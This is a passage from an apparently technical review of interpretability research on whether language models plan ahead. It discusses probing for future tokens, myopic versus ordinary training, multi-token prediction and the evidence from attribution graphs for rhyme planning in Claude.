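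The researchers' simplest method uses a linear map to predict a later token directly from the hidden state. Another method transplants the state into an unrelated text. They run the model on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replace the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", and check whether the model then writes "New York City". An arbitrary prompt may not draw the information out well, so their main method replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors trained to do so.

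On 1,000 test positions, the trained prompt recovered the second token ahead more than 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, at layer 14, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy hardly fell with distance and was still 47 percent for the fourth token ahead. The method did no better on long names such as "New York City", recovering 44, 42 and 37 percent of their second, third and fourth tokens, so such names don't explain the result.

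These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which excluded much of the harder text. When testing a later token, they also supplied the correct tokens before it. For example, when they tested "City", the input already contained "New York", which makes "City" a fairly likely continuation. This probably explains why accuracy hardly fell with distance. The linear maps did not receive these earlier tokens, and at layer 14 they predicted the second token correctly about 25 percent of the time, not far above the baseline.

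Another problem with transplanting is that a success shows only that the state was enough to work out the later token, not that the state already contained it. A state taken from layer 14 still passes through 14 more layers in the new run, and the model can use it again in the next forward pass. If the state at "in" contains only the information that the text is about Madison Square Garden, the rest of the network can work out "York" from that and "New".

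The method also worked best where the text was most predictable. When GPT-J was over 90 percent confident of its next token, the trained prompt recovered the second token 95 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when confidence was below 30 percent. We would expect this pattern if much of the recovered text were like the output of Hanna and Ameisen's model that counts in twos, which is easy to predict even though the model doesn't plan. Pal and colleagues don't describe their finding as planning.

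### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead and did call what they found planning. They recorded hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
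- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The main experiments covered eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters, four trained as assistants and four not. The models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt had only one response to predict. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. The probes also worked, less accurately, on datasets they had not been trained on. The models did far worse than the probes when the researchers asked them to estimate the length of their own answers. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans at least part of its response as soon as it reads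 the prompt.

A simpler explanation for most of these properties is that they can be predicted from the prompt. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem usually gets a longer reply than a question about a capital city, and a word problem with five quantities usually takes more steps than one with two. Someone who had never seen the model could make decent guesses from the prompts alone, so a probe that beats random guessing may only be using these cues. Testing on a second dataset doesn't help much, since the same cues would work there. Correctness is an especially odd thing to call planned, because a probe can predict a wrong answer by detecting that the question is hard, without the model having planned to get it wrong.

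Dong and colleagues also measured probe accuracy for two of the properties at later points in the response. Accuracy began high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as an overall plan followed by more local writing. However, they applied their existing probes to these later positions, so the dip may only mean that hidden states in the middle encode the same information differently.

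The story animal is a better candidate for a plan. In one example, the prompt opens with a sentence about a big car named Dependable and asks for one that introduces a new animal. The model adds a chatty parrot, though nothing in the prompt obviously calls for one. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated this experiment and added the causal test that Dong and colleagues had left for future work. Starting from 1,000 story openings, they kept the cases in which the model introduced one of its four most common animals. A probe on Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. Probes on two of the Qwen-3 models came near 0.6, and those on the others stayed below 0.5.

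The researchers tested causation with activation patching. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

This is strong evidence that the information at the last token does not decide the animal by itself. It doesn't rule out a plan held elsewhere, because the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might matter and that an experiment would have to change all of them. They still think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal don't prepare for it. For example, one continuation mentions "a small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious, so the model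 could have written everything up to "curious" without having settled on a fox.

Probes can therefore recover information that a model barely uses. In some models, Ma and Rui's probes on couplets also found rhyme information that had no effect on the rhyme.

### Comparing hidden states with the text so far

If the prompt gives away the answer, a natural control is to test how well the text alone predicts what comes later. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the instruction "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A separate language model then marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story. It labelled each event as a change within a character (internal), in a relationship between characters (social) or in the outside world (world-state), sometimes with more than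 one label. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 92 percent of the events.

At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun. The researchers scored it by average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every event with a label above every event without it. Making the same guess for every event gives a score equal to the label's overall frequency. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of the story so far. These came from a separate model that had no access to the storyteller's hidden states. One predictor used an embedding of the whole story so far, and the other used the average of embeddings of its parts. The table shows the results for the next event.

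| Storytelling model | Probe's average precision | Gain over a constant guess | Gain over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The probes predicted events better than a constant guess at least four events ahead in every model, and up to nine ahead in Gemma and Qwen. They had a reliable advantage over the text predictors only for the next event. From the second event onward, no model's probe significantly beat both text predictors.

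The choice of baseline therefore changes the conclusion from four or more events ahead to one. This makes sense because a careful reader of a story that sets up a quarrel between two friends could predict a later change in their friendship. Even the advantage for the next event might shrink against a better text predictor. It could also come from information that the model needs for its current token and that happens to help predict what follows, which Wu, Morris and Levine call breadcrumbs.

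Jung and colleagues also tried to control the stories by changing OLMo's hidden states at every step of generation. They added the direction that their probe used to predict social events. At 16 times the direction's normal variation, this raised the share of social events by 17.13 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24.36 points. Doubling the strength produced larger changes (26.07 points up and 32.70 down), but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events then contained no events.

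The same procedure failed in Gemma, although predictions from Gemma's hidden states had been the best. At higher strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events, and much of the text degenerated. So a direction that predicts a later event well may be useless for controlling it.

The success in OLMo doesn't show that the model plans its events either. The researchers changed the hidden states throughout the story, which could have made each sentence a little more social as the model wrote it. To show that OLMo had planned the next event, they would have had to change the hidden state at one event boundary and leave the later ones alone.

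### Answers that take several steps to work out

How much of the future one can decode also depends on the task. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to read the final answer from the hidden states of models that write out their reasoning before answering. On Parity, Cycle and Subsum, which are tasks that combine many explicit steps, readings taken early in the reasoning were close to random. Even on simpler tasks, the readings became stable only near the end of the reasoning.

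The early hidden states sometimes gave a rough indication of the answer, mainly on questions that depend more on understanding the meaning than on explicit steps. But on almost all tasks, answers read from these states were correct less often than the answers the same model gave when it replied without writing any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects the gist of the question and not a precise plan for answering it.

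This seems to conflict with the findings of Dong and colleagues, who decoded multiple-choice answers before the model had written a word. The results probably differ because Dong and colleagues used everyday questions, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out, and asked for one short sentence of explanation. A model can plausibly answer such a question in a single forward pass. If so, the answer can be decoded at the prompt because the model works it out before writing the explanation. A calculation with many dependent steps may need more layers than one forward pass provides, so the model would have no finished answer to decode until it had written some of the steps.

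Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks more directly. They were wary of probes, because a probe is itself a trained model and its accuracy partly reflects what it has learned. They instead measured how much information two parts of a network's computation share. Hidden states contain far too many numbers for this, so the researchers first compressed them. For each group of hidden states, they trained an encoder to assign one code from a limited list, and a decoder to reconstruct the hidden states from that code. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information

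$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the frequency with which the two groups have codes $a$ and $b$ on the same text. If the groups have two equally common codes each, and one group's code always determines the other's, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes are unrelated, it is 0.

The researchers compared two codes in small transformers they trained themselves. One code summarised what the model had computed over the prompt in all layers but the last. The other summarised the final hidden state from which the model produced a given later token. In the first task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The information shared by the two codes was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

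In the second task, the models received the edges of a graph in random order and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Unlike in the path-star experiments, the models learned this task reasonably well. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the models' computation on the prompt shared more information with the second node than with the first. A network that worked backward from the goal would produce this pattern. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the shared information remained fairly high for later nodes and didn't fall steadily as it had for the grammar.

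The difference between the tasks is informative because the method and architecture were the same. The horizon was short where local rules mattered most and longer where the task required a longer one. But mutual information has some of the same weaknesses as a probe. It can be high because the prompt largely determines a later token, even if the model doesn't work that token out early. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct measure of planning and only compare values within an experiment.

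### Paths that the model did not take

Each of these graphs contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the graphs to test whether the model also represented the correct path it didn't write. For problems the model solved, they divided the information that its computation on the prompt shared with the unused correct path by the information it shared with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the computation contained more information about the unused path than about the decoy. They tested models trained in the usual way and models trained to predict several tokens at once.

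| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states encoded more than a list of the edges. The ratios may be much higher on short paths because those paths are easier to find. They have only two intermediate nodes, one next to the start and the other next to the goal, so a model could pick out both correct paths by looking up the edges at each end. On long paths, the middle nodes connect to neither end, and finding them takes more work. Even on long paths, a trace of the second path doesn't show that the model compared the two before choosing, as search would require.

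Sion tested whether a much larger model, Gemma-4-31B, represents paths it does not choose, and ran into most of the difficulties that affect probing. The model read rules describing a graph in which two first moves, A and B, led along separate branches to different rewards, and then answered with one letter. Sion used a probe just before the answer to try to identify a state on the branch the model was about to reject.

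Sion found a flaw in the first version of the experiment before recording any hidden states. The probe was supposed to identify the last state on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, this was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the lowest number. Sion changed the target to the second state on the branch and specified the analysis in advance, to be run once on sealed data. The graphs came in pairs with different rejected branches but the same best choice, and the probe had to be right about both graphs. With six candidates for each graph, random guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of the pairs.

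The probe clearly failed the preregistered test. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, succeeded on 19.5%.

This failure turned out to be weak evidence about the model. The probe had to match the hidden state to one of six arbitrary labels, and it represented each label by its standard encoding, without the surrounding text. In later checks, it could not reliably identify even labels that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move.

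Sion then represented each label by the model's hidden state at the point where it had read that label in the prompt. With this change, the probe identified the rejected state in both graphs for 68.8% of pairs. But only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder could find the state on the chosen branch and name the other one. This elimination method succeeded on 81.8% of pairs, more than the probe that looked for the rejected state directly. High accuracy on this task therefore can't show that the hidden states contain anything specific about the rejected branch.

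To keep a decoder from working by elimination, Sion redesigned the graphs so that the rejected branch forked. One continuation led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired graph swapped them. The model's choice and the list of labels stayed the same. In the main condition, the lines that differed came after the model had read both candidate labels, so the hidden states for those labels were identical in the two graphs. A decoder that used only the labels and the choice would make the same prediction for both graphs and be right exactly half the time. Any higher accuracy would have to come from the hidden state just before the model's answer.

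Sion scored the decoder by its accuracy on single graphs, for which guessing gives 0.5. Sion had first planned to count a pair as a success only if the decoder got both graphs right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this a quarter of the time. But the correct answer always switches within a pair, so a decoder that has no information about the answers and always gives opposite ones gets both right half the time. In a simulation, such a decoder passed the original test every time.

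This time the probe could read the chosen branch, as it should have been able to, identifying the branch's first state among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886 and its continuation with an accuracy of 0.756. For the continuation of the rejected branch, the probe's accuracy was 0.521, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

Sion does not treat this as proof that the model had no representation of the rejected path. The result was exploratory and came from one model, one type of puzzle and one type of probe. Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the differing lines came before the candidate labels. This shows that the order of the text matters, but not whether the model followed the rejected path while deciding. Sion also estimated that a new test with 600 groups of graphs would have about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and decided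 not to run it.

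## Training experiments on whether models compute for later tokens

Probing studies such as *Future Lens* show that a hidden state contains information about later tokens, but not why. The network may do extra computation to prepare for those tokens, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next one. Researchers can test this by removing the part of training that rewards such preparation and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become.

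### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine name two explanations for why a model's computation at one position helps with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it may help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the ones that later positions need, so the model does no separate preparation.

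Neither explanation shows whether a model plans. A network might record at each word which word came before it, so that later positions can look up what followed a name last time. This is pre-caching, but the record describes earlier text and doesn't represent a later word. A network that represents "light" at a line break and uses it to choose whether the next line starts with "The" or "A" is planning backward. Representing "light" improves the very next prediction, so training could produce that representation without pre-caching.

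### Myopic training

Training computes a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss fastest. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but one can track each position's use of them separately. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as position $i$ uses them, the total gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

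The terms with $j = i$ reward each position for predicting its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ exist because later positions attend to earlier ones, and they reward a position for helping those later positions predict their next tokens.

Suppose a model reads a line break and then "A lamp burned", and gives too little probability to "bright" as the next word. Ordinary training propagates this error back through attention to the line break and adjusts the parameters so that the hidden state there would be more useful for predicting "bright". In myopic training, the position at "burned" attends to a copy of that hidden state, which the training algorithm treats as a constant. The error still trains the network to make better use of the earlier state, but no longer trains it to compute a more useful state at the line break.

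A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. Wu, Morris and Levine measure pre-caching by the myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model. They prove that myopic training reaches a solution with the intended property, but only under conditions that include a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

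A small gap means a network can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which a new model reads a trained ordinary model's hidden states from earlier positions and learns only to predict the next token. If the new model clearly beats the ordinary one, the ordinary model was giving up some accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

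### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu, Morris and Levine built a task with numbers instead of words. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, it must output $x_n$. If the switch is on, it must output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

which depends only on the ten previous numbers. A good strategy is for the first layer to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, although the output at that position never needs it. The second layer can then collect ten finished values and add them. Without this preparation, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

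The table gives the error, scaled by how often the switch is on.

| Chance that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

With the switch always on, the myopic model did no better than a model that always outputs zero. Probes on the ordinary models found $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer, as expected under the strategy. The 1 percent row is the most striking, because the network learned to compute the sines even though each had about a 90 percent chance ($0.99^{10}$) of not being needed at any of the next ten positions.

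They found a similar effect in multiplication, using a small GPT-2 network. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model gave the exact answer 99 percent of the time and the myopic model 26 percent. They also padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict but give the network more positions at which to compute. Padding improved the ordinary model, but on products of two five-digit numbers it reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39 to 5 percent.

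### The gap in language models

For ordinary language, Wu, Morris and Levine trained networks with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token only, reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token about 11 percent less probability on average (by geometric mean). Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94 percent of that benefit. The second test found a difference of only 0.02, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token. The myopic model did better at the start of a text but fell behind as the number of earlier positions grew. The paper concludes that breadcrumbs explain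 most of what happens in a model this small.

They then compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between the two grew with size, and they consider pre-caching no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. However, these runs started from models that had already completed ordinary training, so myopic training had to undo any pre-caching they had learned. The gap may have grown partly because this switch disrupted the larger models more.

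Factors other than model size also affect the gap between ordinary and myopic training. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is six times the one in GPT-2, a much larger network. The different training text could explain the larger gap, or the myopic models might have caught up somewhat if they had trained for more than 1,000 steps.

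In one of their toy tasks, the model reads ten random tokens and must then produce whichever token most often followed "A". The natural solution takes two attention layers, one to mark every token that comes right after an "A" and another to count the marked tokens. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for myopic ones. The marks count as pre-caching because they don't help predict the next random token, but they only organise what the model has already read. A large myopia gap could come entirely from this kind of organising.

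*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests a change to the architecture. If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same hidden state, a network should improve when each has its own space. The researchers therefore gave every token two positions. Later tokens can always attend to the first position. The second produces the prediction, and later tokens can attend to it only for the next 64 tokens.

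Separating the two jobs with an extra position lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.68 billion. A control network with the same extra position but no separation improved by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separation itself therefore lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size, and the larger gains in bigger models came from the extra computation. This suggests that these larger gains are not further evidence that preparation matters more in larger models. The two jobs seem to compete, but only mildly.

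### Three routes to a feature

Myopic training measures pre-caching for a model as a whole. To find out which features pre-caching produces, Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient into three parts. For a feature at a particular position and layer, the direct part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through the hidden state there. The pre-cached part passes through the same hidden state but comes from the loss on later tokens. The shared part bypasses that hidden state. It can still affect the feature because all positions use the same parameters, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others.

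To measure the three parts of the update, they trained a small model, used probes to find the directions that represent each feature, then repeated the training with the same starting parameters and data order. At every step of the second run, they calculated how far each part moved each feature towards its final form.

They applied this to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the network doesn't need them for its current prediction. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for each part's total influence. A positive number means that the part helped the network represent the square.

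| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network learned the currently irrelevant squares through the pre-cached and shared parts. The shared part is easy to overlook, and myopic training doesn't remove it. A hidden state may contain information that is useless for the next token simply because the same computation is useful elsewhere in the text.

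In the models trained on children's stories, grammatical features such as parts of speech came mainly from the direct part. Information about how far into the story a token was depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took features from one layer, found passages where each was most active, and deleted it at that token. Keeping the text fixed, they measured how much the deletion changed the model's predictions over a window of about ten tokens. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the score for a feature deleted at position $i$ is

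$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Features with high scores mostly affect later predictions and are treated as pre-cached. Scores for the 14,565 features analysed ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. The highest belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code. Features related to code or formal structure were especially common at both extremes.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps on a broad collection of text to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the same layer's hidden states. If pre-caching explained this ability, the maps should rely most on features with high scores. But a feature's score correlated negatively with the maps' reliance on it at every distance, and the features most useful for predicting ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude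 that look-ahead in language models "arises not from implicit planning".

The evidence for breadcrumbs is good, but the conclusion about planning doesn't follow, because it treats planning as a kind of pre-caching. A plan looks less like pre-caching the more it affects the next word. For example, a feature for "accountant" might be active at "is" in "Someone who handles financial records is". Deleting it should immediately make "an" less likely, but may have little effect on the noun, because the fixed text still contains "an", which already rules out "banker". The feature would get a low score and count as direct, although it meets the condition for backward planning.

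The result is also an average over ordinary text, where few words have to fit a constraint set many tokens earlier. If one token in a thousand were a rhyme and planning reduced the loss on each by 2, the average loss would fall by 0.002, a sixtieth of GPT-2's myopia gap. A linear map trained on such text would gain almost nothing from using rhyme features. Fifty rhyme features would make up 0.3 percent of the features in the correlation and could hardly change its sign. The same objection applies to the myopia gap, which none of these experiments measured on verse.

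Distance is another problem. The rhyme may come eight or ten tokens after the line break, farther ahead than the linear maps can predict, and the distance varies from line to line. Nainani and colleagues similarly object that researchers fixed the distance in advance in earlier studies of future tokens. A map that predicts only the fifth token ahead is poorly suited to finding a plan for the end of a line.

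Experiments on verse are therefore more relevant, but their results are mixed. Maar and colleagues could steer both the rhyme and the words before it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models don't plan. But of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break, so in the others that information could well be a breadcrumb. Gemma 2 2B itself may not plan even in verse, since Nainani and colleagues concluded that it improvises its rhymes.

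### Training on several tokens at once

If next-token training only weakly rewards preparation, a direct reward should produce more of it. Multi-token prediction provides one by training a model to predict the next $k$ tokens from each position. In a common version, each distance has its own output layer, called a head, and the loss is the average over all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{Tk} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

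where $T$ is the length of the text and $p_m$ is the probability from the head for distance $m$. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used only the first head when they tested their models. The models still wrote one token at a time, so any improvement came from training.

On path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes, the model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing the arm, however much data it received. Training it to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100 percent with half a million examples. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, where the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work. Next-token models began to learn this task, but multi-token models did better in most settings. In another task, the model had to choose true or false for each variable to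 satisfy a list of logical conditions. Accuracy was 10.4 percent with next-token training and 87.5 percent when the model was trained to predict seven tokens at once.

Their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests why. On a graph with two short arms, the head for the second token gives the first layer a separate training signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node with an edge into the goal, which is the correct first step. Under next-token training, the two layers have to learn their parts at the same time, and this simplified model failed to do so.

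In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and multi-token training in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained mainly on educational web pages. Their own method adds a small network, which they discard after training, that predicts the model's later hidden states instead of particular tokens. Later tokens were generally easier to decode with probes in the multi-token models, but most of these models were worse at predicting the next token. Hidden states can therefore hold more information about later tokens than ordinary training gives them, as we would expect if most of that information in ordinary models is breadcrumbs.

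The extra information made little difference on 22 general language benchmarks, where no multi-token method clearly beat next-token training. It mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The first step has to leave numbers that can still reach the target. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 24, starting with 1 × 2 leaves 2, 3 and 4, which multiply to 24, but starting with 4 − 3 leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make more than 4.

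On targets absent from training, next-token models solved 46.4 percent of the puzzles, LightMTP models up to 56.7 percent, and models trained with the best multi-token method 58.9 percent. Czinczoll and colleagues also checked after each equation whether the target was still reachable. Both versions of LightMTP kept it reachable more often than next-token training did, and the researchers conclude that such models plan ahead. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it rules out that the models merely made fewer arithmetic mistakes. But a model could also keep the target reachable by learning which first steps usually work, without representing the later ones.

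## Rhyme words chosen before the line in Claude

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly whether a model already represents a particular word when it starts a sentence, which loss figures and puzzle scores cannot show. Later studies of planning in verse often return to their example. The prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token each time, the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

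The last word of the line has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense. Claude did important parts of the computation that produced "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written "His". The researchers had expected it to improvise, with features for the rhyme sound and features for the meaning together promoting "rabbit" over the alternatives at the end of the line.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

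The attribution graph for "rabbit" is built from the replacement model, in which a transcoder with 30 million features replaces Claude's MLPs. Because this model only approximates Claude, the researchers add error nodes for each prompt, which make up the exact difference between the two models but have no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights at their values from Claude's run.

With all of that fixed, features affect one another by simple addition. The input to feature $t$ is

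$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t} + \text{error terms} + \text{constant}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature or input token $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Each product is an arrow in the graph. To trace an output, the researchers start from the word, find the features that contributed most to it, then the features that contributed most to those, and so on back to the prompt. They discard minor contributions and group features with similar meanings by hand.

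The researchers check a graph by changing features in the model. For example, in the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the path to "Austin" runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", as one would expect if the graph was right.

In the graph for "rabbit", features at the token "it" activate features for rhyming words, which in turn activate features at the line break for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". These then contribute to features at the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit". Other features promote parts of the word, such as the "ab" sound it shares with "grab".

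Because both candidate rhyme words are active, Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities in advance. This is a weaker claim than look-ahead, since both words could be active even if the model hasn't worked out a line leading to each.

### Changing the word at the line break

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, or injected different ones. They then measured the probability of the last word, keeping the rest of the second line fixed. The interventions strongly affected this probability. Because the words in between were the same, the effect must have travelled from the line break to the end of the line through attention.

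They then steered at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" found in another poem. Steering changed the last word only when applied at the line break. Suppression could only work there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at that token. But the researchers could inject "green" at any token, and it still had no effect outside the line break, even at "starving", right before the last word. So Jacopin's worry that steering may work best right before the output doesn't apply to this couplet.

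The pattern may arise because the "green" feature is normally active on the word "green", including misspellings of it. In the middle of a line, the feature may only indicate that the current word means green, which would not make "green" more likely as the next word. At the line break, the model apparently uses the same feature to choose the word that will end the next line.

The results above do not test backward planning, so the researchers traced a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit".

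The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and structured the words before it differently. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because one representation causes the final word and a context that fits it.

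To see whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, the researchers tried injecting "rabbit" and "green" on a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The table shows the last words in four of the examples they published as successes.

| First line ends in | Claude's own ending | With "green" injected | With "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | night | green | rabbit |
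| fall | all | green | hare |
| delight | might | green | rabbit |
| Claude | flawed | green | rabbit |

The rest of the line often changed to suit the new ending. Injecting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Some lines fit less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green". The line ending in "hare" suggests the "rabbit" feature represents the animal more than the exact word. It also makes it unclear how strictly the researchers counted successes.

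### Injected words and the model's own words

The injection experiment shows that a representation at the line break can control how the next line ends, even when the result doesn't rhyme. "Green" rhymes with none of the four first lines in the table, and Claude had no reason to choose it. But the experiment doesn't show what Claude does without an injected word, and Claude might not normally keep a planned word at the line break.

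Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, yet injecting such features worked in 70 percent of cases. If the two sets of poems are comparable, injection must sometimes have worked in poems where the method would have found no plan. A strongly injected feature may also have effects that it wouldn't have at its usual level. In an experiment on antonyms in the same paper, the researchers had to inject features at six times their natural activity.

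The suppression experiment answers much of this objection because the model had activated "rabbit" by itself, at the line break on the unaltered prompt. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model instead ended the line with "habit", the other candidate already active there.

The new ending alone would not rule out improvisation, because an improvising model that somehow couldn't use "rabbit" at the end of the line might well choose "habit" as another rhyme for "grab it". The suppression result is convincing because the change was made only at the line break and still affected the line, including the word "like" several words before the rhyme. A model that chose its rhyme at the end of the line would be unlikely to respond to a change made only at the line break, and even less likely to replace "like".

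To inhibit a feature, the researchers typically set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which pushes the model away from "rabbit" instead of only removing the representation. This may exaggerate how much the model depends on the feature. Still, general damage to the hidden state probably wouldn't produce a sensible line that ends in the other candidate rhyme.

The larger limitation is the small number of examples. The sample of 25 poems was used to test injection, while the detailed suppression results come from the carrot couplet. Those results are good evidence that Claude planned the couplet's second line, but they don't show how often it plans.

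### What the graphs leave out

The researchers found features for planned words in half of the couplets, but this doesn't establish how often Claude plans. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for the other planned words, in which case Claude might plan nearly every couplet. They also suggest that Claude may not always plan, so it might improvise about half of them.

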